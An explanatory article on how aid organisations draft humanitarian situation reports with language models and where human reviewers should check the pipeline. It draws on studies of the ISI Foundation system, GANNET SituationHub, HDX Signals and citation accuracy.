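# Human Oversight and Accountability for AI-Generated Humanitarian Situation Reports

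## What a situation report is and how a language model drafts one

A humanitarian situation report, or sitrep, is a short, dated document in which an aid organisation describes what has happened in an emergency, what people need, what agencies are doing and where help is still missing. Governments, donors and relief agencies use these reports to decide where to send staff, supplies and money. Staff have traditionally written them from whatever documents had come in that day or week. Since 2023 researchers, and then a few organisations in the aid sector, have built software that produces a first draft with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The organisation still publishes the report under its own name, so it has to decide who checks the draft and who answers for it if a figure is wrong.

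### Contents, readers and uses

The closest thing to a standard definition of a situation report comes from the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which coordinates relief work among UN agencies, governments and charities. *Situation Report (Sitrep)*, an entry in OCHA's product guidance, describes "a concise operational document" that supports coordination and gives an update on current needs, response and gaps (needs that the response does not yet meet). The readers include the heads of aid agencies in the country, the government, donors, civil society groups, headquarters staff and members of the clusters, which are groups that each coordinate a single sector such as health, shelter or food security.

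OCHA's *Digital Situation Report (DSR)* lists the minimum content for an online format that OCHA used for some years: two to five highlights, a key image, at least one key figure, one contact and one further item. OCHA withdrew the format in December 2024, but the same elements appear in ordinary reports. OCHA's *Ethiopia* update for 2024 names the office that produced it, with cluster coordinators and partners, and gives the period it covers and an address for questions. Its first highlight is that the government and humanitarian partners reached 11.4 million people with at least one type of assistance. That is a claim, meaning one checkable statement, and a checker has to establish the number, the period, who did the counting and what "reached" means. Under that wording, a family that received one hygiene kit may count the same as one that received food all year.

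OCHA issues situation reports frequently early in an emergency, then replaces them with a periodic Humanitarian Bulletin. After the Vanuatu earthquake of December 2024, OCHA's first flash update was dated 17 December, and the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, which restores communications, issued its own situation reports on 18 and 23 December, according to the cluster's *Operational updates*. Individual agencies also publish situation reports. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, calls them its main tool for monitoring its humanitarian response. Its *State of Palestine Humanitarian Situation Report No. 34 (Year-End)* belongs to a series that covers children's needs, UNICEF's work and its funding requirements.

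Three other kinds of document resemble a situation report but do different jobs. A needs assessment is a study of how many people need what, and agencies use it for months of planning. A funding appeal sets out a plan and its cost. OCHA's *IM Products* lists the country-level versions of these two, the Humanitarian Needs Overview and the Humanitarian Response Plan, separately from situation reports. OCHA's *Global humanitarian overview 2025*, part of an annual series, combines needs and required resources for the whole world. A situation report takes figures from both kinds of document and goes out of date quickly. The third kind, a news summary, recounts events but usually includes little about which agency is delivering what, or where no agency is delivering aid. A language model supplied mainly with press articles can therefore produce a fluent account of the week that omits the response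 and the gaps in it, which a coordinator needs to know.

The guidance makes the effect of these reports on decisions seem easier to establish than it is. OCHA's *We inform* states that responders need reliable data on where affected people are, what they urgently need and who is best placed to help. In UN peacekeeping, weekly situation reports supply the core of the Secretariat's briefing notes to the Security Council. However, *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) cites findings that many UN reports are seldom read by their intended audience. In a two-year review summarised in OCHA's *DSR editorial guidelines*, readers preferred content closer to real time, more graphics and more analysis. A tool that drafts in minutes appeals to an office facing those demands.

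### From field office to publication

Information normally moves upwards from people close to the emergency. Under the Food Security Cluster's handbook section *4.4.1. Reporting to OCHA*, coordinators report where partners are working, where gaps remain, how many people have received help and how much funding has arrived. Country offices do something similar within a single agency. IOM, the UN migration agency, offers its staff a template for consolidating their inputs and advises them to check that the numbers add up. A reporting officer then compiles the submissions, while information management staff supply maps, graphs and figures. OCHA describes its role as giving the "big picture of the entire humanitarian environment", though partners may know their own sector better than OCHA does.

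Someone senior then approves the text. OCHA's *Product Catalogue* requires a review and clearing process within the office before publication. Other organisations specify who approves the report. The UN sends disaster assessment and coordination (UNDAC) teams into the field early in an emergency. UNDAC's *Chapter F Information management* (2021) requires them to clear all reporting with the Team Leader and address it to the UN's senior humanitarian official in the country. CARE's *4.5 Distributing the sitrep*, from the charity's emergency toolkit, gives the decision to the Country Director or a delegate. The clearing officer is the person who approves a report for release in the organisation's name. The reviewer, who may be a different person, is the analyst who checks the draft against its sources.

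Many humanitarian reports are published on ReliefWeb, a site that OCHA has run since 1996. It publishes over 50,000 reports a year from more than 2,000 organisations and receives about 15 million unique visitors, according to ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information*. Drafting software also gets much of its material there. About 40% of the content in the collection that Decostanzi and colleagues used came from ReliefWeb. A wrong figure that one agency publishes there can therefore appear in another agency's machine-written draft, with a citation that makes it look reliable.

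Peacekeeping missions follow a stricter chain, which the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Integrated Reporting from Peacekeeping Operations to UNHQ* (2019) sets out step by step:

1. The heads of the mission's components (military, police, human rights, humanitarian affairs and others) submit their information to a Joint Operations Centre by an agreed hour.
2. The Centre cross-checks the inputs. If several components report the same incident, its staff validate the accounts and merge them into one.
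3. The Centre uploads the draft to a secure repository, which notifies the officials with power to approve it.
4. The mission's Chief of Staff approves the report, and only then can authorised readers at headquarters open it. For the daily report the deadline is 5 a.m. New York time.

The same procedure sets content rules that any drafting tool would have to meet. Staff must mark insufficient or unverified information and follow it up in a later report. They must also indicate how reliable the source is and how credible the information is, and label comment as comment. The Centre remains the first contact for questions from headquarters. Unlike humanitarian sitreps, peacekeeping sitreps are confidential, so outsiders who might notice a mistake never see them. The procedure was due for review in 2021, and a written rule doesn't show how carefully a tired Chief of Staff reads a report.

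A model that compiles the draft does the work of the reporting officer or the Joint Operations Centre. A human compiler has read the submissions and can telephone the people who sent them. The sample directive in the peacekeeping procedure includes a request that contributing offices keep staff available for such follow-up. When a model compiles the draft, the clearing officer may receive a text that no staff member has yet compared with its sources.

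### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating this prediction, a fragment of a word at a time. Training lets it draw on wide knowledge and write fluently in the style of official reports, but prediction includes no separate step to check whether a sentence is true. The model can therefore produce a displacement figure that appears in no document and state it in the same tone as a correct one. This is usually called hallucination, which an editor's note to Mahanta and Johnson, in *Beyond the algorithm*, defines as a false or misleading response presented as a certain fact.

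Most systems for drafting situation reports try to limit hallucination with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software collects documents and converts passages from them into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. To answer a question, it converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*. A user enters a country and two dates. The system fetches news articles, conflict records, ReliefWeb reports and World Bank indicators, retrieves the ten entries that best match a query about conflict and social unrest, and prompts a model to write up recent insights, trends and recommendations from them.

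Retrieval gives a reviewer source passages to check the draft against, which an unaided model does not, but three kinds of error remain possible. The model may misstate a passage or cite the wrong one. The passage may be false or out of date. The software may also fail to retrieve the most important document, in which case every sentence of the draft can match its citation while the report as a whole misleads. Comparing sentences with their citations will expose the first kind of error, but it will expose the other two only by luck, if at all.

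### Prototypes and services in use

This line of research began with SmartBook, a 2023 prototype that generates structured reports. Decostanzi and colleagues, who built on it, consider it limited to news-like sources and note that it lacks internal quality checks. Their own system, from the ISI Foundation in Turin, groups passages by topic, generates questions, answers them with citations and summarises the answers, all without human intervention. They tested it on 1,117 documents about 13 emergencies, including floods in Afghanistan and the conflict in Sudan. Five experts from UNICEF and Data Friendly Space, which develops AI tools for humanitarian analysis, advised on the design and judged the output, but none of them had to approve a report that a relief operation was waiting for.

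Nemkova and colleagues, working in the neighbouring field of peacebuilding, produced 60 reports from 15 combinations of country and period, using two models and two prompts. Two senior staff of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) assessed the reports and gave them a little under two thirds of the available points for relevance and completeness. Several of the researchers also had UNDP affiliations, so this was not really an outside evaluation. Both research teams used models released in 2024 and 2025, which are no longer the strongest available, so their results are weak evidence of a newer model's error rate.

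Most evidence from live use comes from Data Friendly Space, which develops and runs GANNET SituationHub, a RAG system that draws only on sources people have selected. The Paris Peace Forum's *GANNET* (2025) lists an early deployment for Sudan, and Mahanta and Johnson describe later ones for Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, where analysts edit the output before publication. On the product's web page, *GANNET SituationHub*, Data Friendly Space offers weekly and monthly reports and promises that expert analysts keep all outputs accurate and free of bias. Mahanta and Johnson, however, report that government propaganda got into the Myanmar system's analytical output before a human reviewer flagged it. Their account is the more useful of the two because it runs against the developer's interest, but it doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed.

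OCHA itself publishes model-written text in a narrower product, HDX Signals, which sends an email alert when a dataset on conflict, displacement, food insecurity, farming conditions or market prices shows marked deterioration. The email contains a chart, a map and a short model-written summary. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Introducing HDX Signals*, at the launch in June 2024 the team shaded the summary grey and labelled it as AI-generated, a person reviewed all email content before sending, and the team planned regular spot checks for hallucinations. The review was still in place in early 2025, when the Centre's *HDX Signals alerting humanitarians to deteriorating crises* reported that the UN's emergency fund had used the alerts to inform allocations of more than US$46 million to seven countries. Both accounts date from when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries. The Centre's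 *Prompts* now names GPT-5 and prints the instructions in full, but does not describe the review.

Six of the eight instructions for the longer summaries tell the model to leave out or play down specific numbers. The figures in an alert come mainly from the dataset, and the model adds a few sentences of context, so the human reviewer has a small, well-defined job. Situation reports can't be produced entirely this way, because much of their content is figures scattered across other people's documents. ReliefWeb ran into this difficulty in a pilot with the company Dataminr. The partners built working prototypes that translated reports and extracted key figures, but extracting figures raised questions about consistency and validation that were never resolved, and staffing changes ended the work before either prototype reached production.

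### Oversight and accountability

These systems often come with the promise of a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers both oversight and accountability. Oversight is the power to inspect, change or stop a draft. Accountability is the duty to explain a report after publication, accept the consequences if it is wrong and put things right.

Suppose a draft report on a flood gives the number of displaced people in a district as 48,000, but the figure in the source is 4,800. In one office, the director must sign every report, but she receives this one ten minutes before the deadline, without its sources, and has no authority to delay it. She will have to answer for the error, so she is accountable, but she has no real chance of finding it and therefore has no oversight. In another office, an analyst can exercise oversight because he has the sources, a free afternoon and the power to block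 publication, but he misses the extra zero. This office has no accountability, because the report goes out with no contact or named approver, and nobody has a duty to reply or issue a correction when a local relief committee objects.

The distinction matters for Mahanta and Johnson's claim that, under their approach, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement when people remain the ultimate decision-makers. This rule is clear enough about who is to blame, but it is fair only if those people can exercise that judgement. Mahanta and Johnson also warn that reviewers who do not understand a system's limits risk becoming "passive validators". The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026) calls for human involvement at every level of AI use, so a signature at the end would not be enough.

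Accountability in the humanitarian sector is divided among many parties even when no language model is involved. According to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the cluster system divides it among lead agencies so that no single agency answers for the whole response. The Humanitarian Coordinator in each country holds overall accountability for coordination and delivery. For a single figure in an OCHA report, a charity may have done the count, a cluster passed on the number and an official cleared it. Drafting software adds its developer and whoever configured it, and neither has a customary place in this chain of accountability.

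## Choosing where people check the pipeline

A checkpoint is a point in the drafting process where a named person must inspect something and can stop or change it. Most offices already have one at the end, when the clearing officer approves the report. The easiest way to introduce a language model is to rely on that same check for the model's draft. But many errors are no longer visible by the time the draft is written, so the clearing officer can't catch them by reading it.

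The ISI Foundation's system is useful for tracing where errors begin, because Decostanzi and colleagues published its code and prompts and tested several of its steps separately. Other tools differ in detail, but any tool that writes long reports from retrieved documents has to choose documents and topics, find passages and condense them.

### Documents and topics

The system draws on a collection that Data Friendly Space compiled from 142 online sources, including ReliefWeb, The New Humanitarian, the BBC and Al Jazeera. For each report, the researchers chose a country and a week and took every document that matched both. A geolocation program inferred each document's country, and a person confirmed it. This manual step is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the system runs "without human intervention". An office that used the software without this step would be relying on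 a process the researchers did not test.

The collection may contain a false report or a document labelled with the wrong country. The software reads only text, so it ignores maps, images and tables, where agencies often put their figures on displacement and funding. A reader of the finished report may recognise a dubious publisher in the citations but cannot see documents that were never collected. A reviewer at a checkpoint here would inspect the list of documents, with the issuer, country and date of each, and note which districts and sectors have no documents.

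The software then cuts the documents into passages of four sentences. This can separate a figure from the warning that it is provisional. It groups passages with similar meanings into topics, using a clustering method that determines the number of groups and can set aside passages that fit none of them. The number of topics ranged from 6 to 32 and had almost no relation to the number of documents. For the Israel-Hamas war, 122 documents for one week in May produced 32 topics, while 143 documents for a week in the autumn produced 7.

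Decostanzi and colleagues attribute this spread to differences in the material. The settings may also matter, since the researchers chose them by random search, partly using scores from another language model. Readers of a finished report see the topic headings but not the passages that the software did not assign to any topic. Before drafting begins, an analyst could read the list of topics in a few minutes, looking for places or sectors in trouble that have no topic and for topics that mix places with different needs.

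### Questions and the filter that removes them

For each topic, GPT-4o writes questions for the report to answer. The system prompts it three times, removes near-duplicates and keeps a sample of six. These questions largely determine what the report contains, because the software answers no others.

Three humanitarian experts judged 150 of the questions that survived the whole selection process. On average they rated 84.7% as relevant to the emergency, 84.0% as important and 76.4% as urgent. One expert found 92.7% relevant and another 72.7%. They mostly judged different questions, which may explain part of that gap, but they agreed only moderately on the questions they shared. One poor question was about the occupational safety of people in a cash-for-work scheme in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. The scheme appeared in a source document, but a report on floods did not need it. A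 final reader can spot and cut such padding. The experts' scores do not cover questions that the model never wrote or that the system had already discarded.

In the next step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash filters the questions as an LLM judge, a language model that scores or filters the output of a language model. It rejects any question that concerns another place, is too political, deals with the past or the distant future, or is too vague or too specific.

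To test the filter, the three researchers labelled 200 unfiltered questions themselves and compared their decisions with the model's. The filter's precision was 82.4%, meaning the researchers would also have kept that share of the questions it kept. Its recall was 76.2%, so it discarded about 24% of the questions the researchers would have kept (95% confidence interval roughly 17% to 31%).

These figures need some caution because the system's own designers, rather than humanitarian analysts, set the standard, and they picked the final label at random where they disagreed. Some of the measured error may therefore come from the labels. Losing a question also does not always mean losing information, since the answer to a neighbouring question may include the same facts. Decostanzi and colleagues describe the result as good practical alignment with human consensus, which is fair for a tool that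 removes clutter but a weaker recommendation for a step that determines what a relief report leaves out.

The filter's rules are generally sensible, but they can exclude important humanitarian questions. To give two hypothetical examples, the filter could reject "Is a blockade keeping fuel from hospitals?" as too political and "How many people have fled across the border?" because it concerns another country. A checkpoint here would show an analyst each rejected question and the rule it failed, and let her restore any of them. The finished report doesn't list the rejected questions, so nobody can do this from the report alone.

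### Answers, citations and summaries

For each remaining question, the software generates several versions of the query, searches with all of them and merges the rankings. Gemini then generates an answer from the best-ranked passages and cites them. When the sources contained no clear answer, the output sometimes included an acknowledgement of this followed by speculation, which an attentive reader can notice. Passages that the search missed are harder to detect. To find them, a reviewer needs to see the passages ranked just below the ones Gemini used.

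A further step tries to repair wrong citations. For each claim, the software gives every retrieved passage a score:

score = 0.8 × word overlap + 0.2 × similarity of meaning

Word overlap is the number of words the claim and the passage share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The second term compares the passage with the original question, not with the claim. Most of the score therefore depends on shared vocabulary, and situation reports constantly reuse the same vocabulary.

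The repair can give a correct claim a citation that contradicts it. Suppose that, for the flood that displaced 4,800 people, the model this time correctly writes "Floods displaced 4,800 people in the district." The passage it used reads "Officials registered 4,800 people who fled their homes after flooding in the district." It shares 5 of 15 different words with the claim, an overlap of 0.33. Another agency's mistaken report reads "Floods displaced 48,000 people in the district." It shares 6 of 8, an overlap of 0.75. After weighting, the mistaken passage leads by 0.60 to 0.27. The other term adds at most 0.2, so it would not reverse the order. The example is deliberately extreme, and real passages are longer. Still, a hurried reviewer who sees such a citation might change the right number to the wrong one. The checkpoint here should show the citation from before the repair alongside the new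 one. Even after the repair, only about three quarters of claims had full support from their citations.

GPT-4o next condenses the answers into a summary of each topic. It also writes summaries for the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover health, education, poverty and other matters. In both kinds of summary, it can drop a date or combine counts from different periods. The final report comes in four versions, with full answers or summaries, arranged by topic or by goal. A clearing officer who has read one version has not checked the other three, so an office should decide which one it publishes. The executive summary comes from a separate round of retrieval. At this checkpoint, a checker compares it with the answers to see whether the emphasis is right and the dates and qualifications are intact. A final reader can question the emphasis but would have to open the sources to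 find a lost qualification.

### Why the final draft hides omissions

Suppose a clinic reports suspected cholera in a displacement camp in Sudan. Any of several failures could keep cholera out of the finished situation report. The collection may not include the clinic's report, or the report may have the wrong country label. The clustering step may leave its only passage about cholera outside every topic. GPT-4o may write no question about it, or Gemini may reject the question. The search may miss the passage, or the summary may omit it.

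Comparing sentences with their citations will not reveal this gap. Neither will reading the executive summary, because the software builds it only from passages it has already used to answer a question. To notice the gap, the reviewer needs a source outside the draft, such as last week's report, a list of the documents collected or a phone call to the camp.

The comparison between the ISI system and SmartBook, an earlier prototype, suggests that experienced readers can easily accept a report with thin coverage. SmartBook's grouping method produced many topics with only two documents each, and SmartBook discards such topics, so a substantial part of the collection was lost. The experts still rated its shorter, simpler reports well for ease of use, which Decostanzi and colleagues attribute to the reduced coverage. This evidence is only suggestive, because just five experts took part and the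 researchers had not asked them to look for omissions.

Forecasting tools have a related problem. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) reports that areas with incomplete data sometimes appeared less at risk than conditions on the ground suggested, so analysts flagged those areas for closer review. Utkar gives no figures and writes for Omdena, which develops such tools, but an office that drafts situation reports could do the same with little effort. It could list the number of documents for each district and sector in a table, where a zero would show a gap in coverage.

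### Four errors in GANNET

The fullest account of such errors in live use comes from a developer writing about its own system. Mahanta and Johnson describe four errors in GANNET SituationHub and use them to argue for human control. The cases show how these errors happen, but don't establish how frequent they are.

After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, GANNET automatically took in government propaganda from sources that people had chosen. The material used the language and layout of ordinary crisis updates, and GANNET had no means of telling the two apart, so the propaganda reached the analytical output. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, a partner that serves aid agencies in the country, flagged it during a manual review. Data Friendly Space staff then excluded it, by their account before it could inform decisions. The error entered at source selection, and the partner caught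 it near the end of the pipeline. Catching it earlier would have required checking individual documents, since approval of a source does not cover everything that source later publishes.

That check would also need someone who knows the country. According to the CDAC Network's *Snapshot* (2025) of the information environment after the earthquake, local media, volunteers, youth networks and village committees had become primary sources of community information. Admitting only well-known international publishers might have kept out the propaganda, but it would also have excluded these local sources.

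In another case GANNET cited a document from *Humanitarian Action for Children*, UNICEF's series of funding appeals, but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon. Mahanta and Johnson trace this to mistakes in ingesting and tagging the documents. They say that analysts escalate such errors to the technical team, but they don't say who noticed this one or whether it was found before publication. The citation would have looked credible to anyone who did not open the document. A small, routine check of the country tag at intake could have caught the error. According to *Smarter, Faster, Better*, ReliefWeb uses AI to tag new documents by country, content type and source, and a person then reviews each one. An office that takes documents from elsewhere has to arrange the same check itself.

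GANNET also repeatedly merged information on Gaza and the West Bank. Gaza faced an acute emergency while the West Bank had different problems, so the combined account understated conditions in Gaza and misdescribed needs in the West Bank. The error came from the geographical unit the system used, so it could occur even if every sentence had a good source. Mahanta and Johnson describe manual editing before publication, which suggests that analysts caught at least some instances in the drafts. The lasting fix was to have the system work by governorate, a smaller administrative area. Someone who knew the humanitarian response could have asked for this when the team chose the settings, before the first draft. The ISI system has a similar weakness. It selects documents by country and then groups passages by meaning, so passages about hunger in two very different provinces can end up in one topic.

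The remaining problem was wording. Media sources called the same soldiers "occupation forces" or "Israeli military", and the same acts "deliberate targeting" or "military operations". Early drafts carried over language that was technically accurate but unsuitable for a humanitarian report. Analysts edited the text before publication, and the technical team changed the prompts and the selection of sources. An agreed list of terms could have prevented much of this, but drawing one up is itself a political decision. The team also had a policy of not naming certain organisations, to protect staff and keep access to people in need. Mahanta and Johnson accept that this makes the reports less descriptively accurate, and argue that people should make the choice consciously instead of leaving it to a prompt.

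The Centre for Humanitarian Data has written a choice of this kind into its prompt for displacement alerts in HDX Signals. It instructs the model to give the main reasons people fled, but not to assign responsibility or use emotive language about any party to a conflict. Under these instructions, the model may describe people fleeing an attack without naming the attackers. Readers of the alert cannot tell whether the source left out the name or the model omitted it because of the instructions. Because such a rule affects every draft, someone with the authority to set editorial policy needs to approve it. By publishing its prompts, the Centre at least lets outsiders object.

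### Cost, delay and coverage

People can check the sources, the intermediate outputs, the final draft or the published report. Checking sources means looking for false, mislabelled and missing documents. Reviewers can do much of this before the deadline, but the number of documents makes it difficult. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Insecurity Insight, an organisation that monitors violence affecting aid, health care and education. A classifier scored news articles for relevance, and staff reviewed those above a threshold. The organisation wanted the classifier to find at least 85% of relevant English-language articles. When the team added a much larger news database, meeting that target would have raised the estimated number of articles to review each week from 46 to 951.

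Insecurity Insight chose a stricter threshold, which would flag an estimated 367 articles a week. Recall fell to 0.33 in one of the paper's tables and 0.41 in another, so the organisation accepted missing about three fifths to two thirds of relevant articles. Four months after deployment, the system was flagging 496 articles a week in three languages, of which staff appear to have labelled 171. They confirmed 154 as relevant, compared with 43 before deployment. This improvement took about three times the work, and staff capacity had still determined how much the system would miss. The researchers worked for Dataminr, which built the classifier, and the system was used to monitor incidents, not to write reports.

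An office that covers one emergency has an easier task. The ISI system used between 47 and 143 documents for each weekly report. At half a minute per document, a person could check the issuer, country and date of all of them in roughly 25 to 70 minutes. Checking whether a plausible document is propaganda takes longer, but only some documents need that check.

Checking intermediate outputs lets staff find information that was lost between the documents and the draft. If the ISI system keeps six questions for each topic, as its description implies, an event with 6 topics has 36 questions before filtering and one with 32 topics has 192. At 15 seconds each, reading them all takes between 9 and 48 minutes, and reading only the rejected ones takes less. The total delay is longer than the reading time because the pipeline has to wait until the analyst is free. Staff also need an interface that displays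 the rejected material, and ordinary drafting tools may not have one.

Agent-based systems, in which software has some freedom in how it carries out a series of steps, can produce more intermediate work for people to inspect. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes an "AI Situation Room" from iMMAP, a humanitarian information management organisation. Its central component searches sources, compares evidence, generates alternative interpretations and assigns a confidence level to each. An analyst could challenge an interpretation before it became a paragraph in the report. Pizzini and colleagues write that people remain involved "at critical stages" and that pilots improved the traceability of judgements. Their conference abstract doesn't name the stages or give any figures, so it supports the design only as an idea worth testing.

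Checking the final draft is the most familiar option and requires the fewest technical changes. Reviewers can catch misquoted figures, unsuitable wording and obvious padding at this stage, but the check doesn't scale well. Annotators of the ISI system found an average of seven to eight claims per answer, so a report with 20 answers contains about 150. The draft costs less than two dollars to generate, but checking it in full at one minute per claim takes two and a half hours, just before the deadline.

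The International Rescue Committee found in early pilots that AI systems for answering people's questions met its quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%. Staff still had to review the responses before sharing them. If one response in four falls short and nobody knows in advance which one, reviewers have to read them all. The same reasoning applies to claims in a draft situation report, although the pilots tested replies to individuals.

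Checking after publication adds no delay and takes little work at first. It can also draw on people who know far more than the drafting office, including district residents. However, readers can report only the errors they notice, and if a report omits a cholera outbreak, the people most likely to object may never see it. By the time a correction appears, a donor may have acted on the error and another agency may have copied it.

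Data Friendly Space describes the timing of GANNET's human checks in two ways. In the four-step method on its product page, human review comes before the AI analyzes the material and generates the report, but in the FAQ on the same page, the company promises expert review of all AI outputs. Review before the analysis could have stopped the propaganda and the Cameroon report, but not the merging of Gaza and the West Bank, which happens during the analysis. A buyer should ask for the actual sequence, with the name of the person at each step.

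### Full automation with later feedback, or analysts in charge

Supporters of full automation can point to emergencies that receive no regular report because no office has the staff to write one. An imperfect draft, clearly labelled and generated for under two dollars, may serve people there better than none. Human review also limits how much material an organisation can consider, as Insecurity Insight found, because staff time is limited. An organisation that published automatically and corrected often could cover more places and direct its experts to the errors that readers report.

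Disaster alerts provide a precedent. According to PreventionWeb's *GDACS earthquake alerts*, the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, a joint UN and European Commission service, sent automatic alerts to some 25,000 subscribers immediately after sudden disasters. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) automatically issues estimates of earthquake losses and updates them as new readings arrive. But analysts review the earthquake data first, and if the initial alert is orange or red, the two highest levels, seismologists review the data again along with the loss estimates. Only 117 of the 10,513 alerts that USGS issued between September 2010 and December 2025 ended at those levels. People therefore check the earthquake data every time, but check the loss estimates for only roughly one alert in ninety.

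Situation reports lack the conditions that make this arrangement safe. Governments and armed groups often have an interest in how many people appear hungry or displaced, a problem that seismometer readings don't have. An expert interviewed by The Independent about famine warnings said that governments can inflate crop yields in national statistics. Famine thresholds are numerical, but the experts who apply them still have to weigh poor data and political trade-offs. Feedback is also slower and less certain. The next sensor reading corrects an earthquake estimate within minutes, but a situation report can repeat an error, such as merging two territories, every week until someone objects.

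The case for leaving analysts in charge throughout is therefore that comparing a draft with its sources does not catch some kinds of error. To avoid such errors in Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, people had to recognise a government's style of propaganda, know that two areas needed separate treatment and decide which words would endanger staff. Mahanta and Johnson conclude that analysts must keep authority over the output and be able to override the system. The objection is that all four errors occurred in a system that already had analysts, and that analysts bring biases of their own. Their authority is useful only if they can exercise it before the system has settled the geography, the sources and the questions.

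Decostanzi and colleagues describe a fully automatic system, but their discussion is closer to this position, calling human feedback throughout the pipeline "essential for ensuring oversight and accountability". On the present evidence, automatic publication is defensible for short alerts based on a fixed dataset, provided people check the data. For a situation report on a contested emergency, the system should not publish automatically, and analysts should have at least one chance to intervene before it produces a draft.

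### A set of checkpoints

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (2026) recommends mapping the points of human review before deployment and assigning each to someone with the knowledge and authority to act. It also warns that overriding the system must not feel risky or bureaucratic. Data Friendly Space contributed expertise to the guide, so the guide isn't independent support for that organisation's approach, but its advice fits the errors above. The table applies this advice to a pipeline like the ISI Foundation's, though nobody has tested this particular set of checks. A small office that cannot staff every row should first add the set-up and source checks to its existing approval, since they take the least time close to the deadline and address errors that later reviewers are unlikely to see.

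| Stage | Person | Question asked | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, and any later change to prompts or settings | Senior analyst for the country, with the developer | Do the geographical units, terms and filter rules suit this emergency? | Can keep the tool out of use until the settings are right |
| Source selection | Information officer with local knowledge | Who issued each document, is its country label correct, and which districts or sectors have no documents? | Can add or remove documents and hold back drafting |
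| Topics and rejected questions | Specialists in the main sectors, such as health or protection | Which needs have no question, and which rejected questions belong in the report? | Can split topics and restore questions before the software writes answers |
| Draft | Reviewer | Does each claim match the right source, and does the wording suit the context? | Can change or delete claims, or return the draft |
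| Clearance | Clearing officer | Did the earlier checks take place, and is the chosen version fit to release? | Can delay or refuse publication |
| After publication | Named contact in the issuing office | What do readers, partners or affected people dispute? | Can correct or withdraw the report and suspend the tool |

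## Checking a draft before it is cleared

A draft usually has the headings of a professional situation report, figures under most of them and citations after many sentences, but it can still be wrong. A claim is supported if the passage it cites states it, but to be true it must describe the emergency correctly on the date the report gives. Because a mistaken or outdated source can support a false claim, the reviewer has to check dates, definitions and other sources as well as the cited passage.

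### Topics covered and figures missed

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 professional reports with 261 model-written ones on five disasters: Cyclone Idai in 2019, Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, and the Kerala floods of 2018. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the drafts. Each model was given both a general prompt and a prompt that listed the topics to cover, giving four groups of drafts.

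Kumar measured completeness with a list of 15 categories of information that professional reports contain, such as casualties, displacement, funding, access constraints and the report's own date and issuer. A language model proposed categories from 56 reports on Cyclone Idai, and Kumar merged, renamed and approved them. Language models then gave each report 1 point for each category that was present, half a point for each that was partly present and nothing for each that was absent. The report's score is the average of these points.

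On Cyclone Idai, the best group of drafts scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.049 to 0.059). Under a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the professional reports scored higher, at 0.845 to 0.819. The scoring also ignored everything after the first 20,000 characters of a report, which lowered the scores of long professional reports. When Kumar had 12 of these scored in full, they gained 0.056 on average. A well-prompted draft therefore seems to cover the expected topics about as fully as a professional report, or slightly less so.

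The drafts did much worse on figures. Kumar used a program to extract the numbers from each draft and from official reports published on the same day, then looked for exact matches. The drafts contained 11.0% of the official figures for Idai, 5.4% for Irma and 8.9% for Maria, the three disasters with enough reports for a solid comparison. They did better on deaths, injuries and missing people, with 33.0%, 52.1% and 12.5%. Only about 15% of the drafts' own figures appeared in the same-day official reports, and the rest are unverified but not necessarily false.

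The main reason was that the models read only English-language tweets, at most 400 from each day. On the three main events, between 14.3% and 19.6% of the official figures matched a number in that day's tweets. Even this overstates what was available, because when Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, only 4 referred to the same fact. Most official figures were not in the input, so a stronger model could not have recovered them. An office whose tool reads agency reports should not expect it to miss 90% of official figures, but the result still matters to that office because the scores for topic coverage did not reveal the missing figures.

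The drafts were also weaker than professional reports at stating their own date, issuing organisation and number in the series. They scored 0.20 to 0.46 points lower on the same scale, across all five disasters and under every judge. Some of this is easy to fix, since the office knows its own name and the number of its last report, but finding the date of each figure in the text takes longer.

The study is limited because one person designed it, approved the categories and did the hand-checking, and because 44 of the 56 reports behind the categories came from OCHA. Both drafting models also belong to one family, and no relief office used the drafts. The counts of figures are firmer evidence because they do not depend on the categories or the model judges. Kumar advises reviewers to check a draft's figures, dates and sources rather than its headings.

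### How often the citations hold up

Decostanzi and colleagues had annotators check 130 answers from the ISI Foundation's system, ten for each of 13 emergencies. The answers contained 983 claims. The cited passages fully supported 76.4% of these (a measure called citation recall) and partly supported 5.9%, leaving almost 18% unsupported.

The annotators also judged each of the 1,146 citations. They found that 76.3% fully supported the claim they were attached to (the citation precision) and another 5.9% partly supported it. Citation precision is so close to the other measure because most claims had a single citation. Every unsupported claim had only one citation, but so did most supported claims, so a reviewer can't use the number of citations to pick out the unsupported ones.

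Elsewhere in the paper, Decostanzi and colleagues write that 86.6% of claims had full or partial support, but the figures in their table add up to 82.3%, and they do not explain the difference. The table is the safer source because it separates full from partial support and matches the abstract. At the table's rate of full support, a report with 150 claims would contain about 35 that the cited passages do not fully support.

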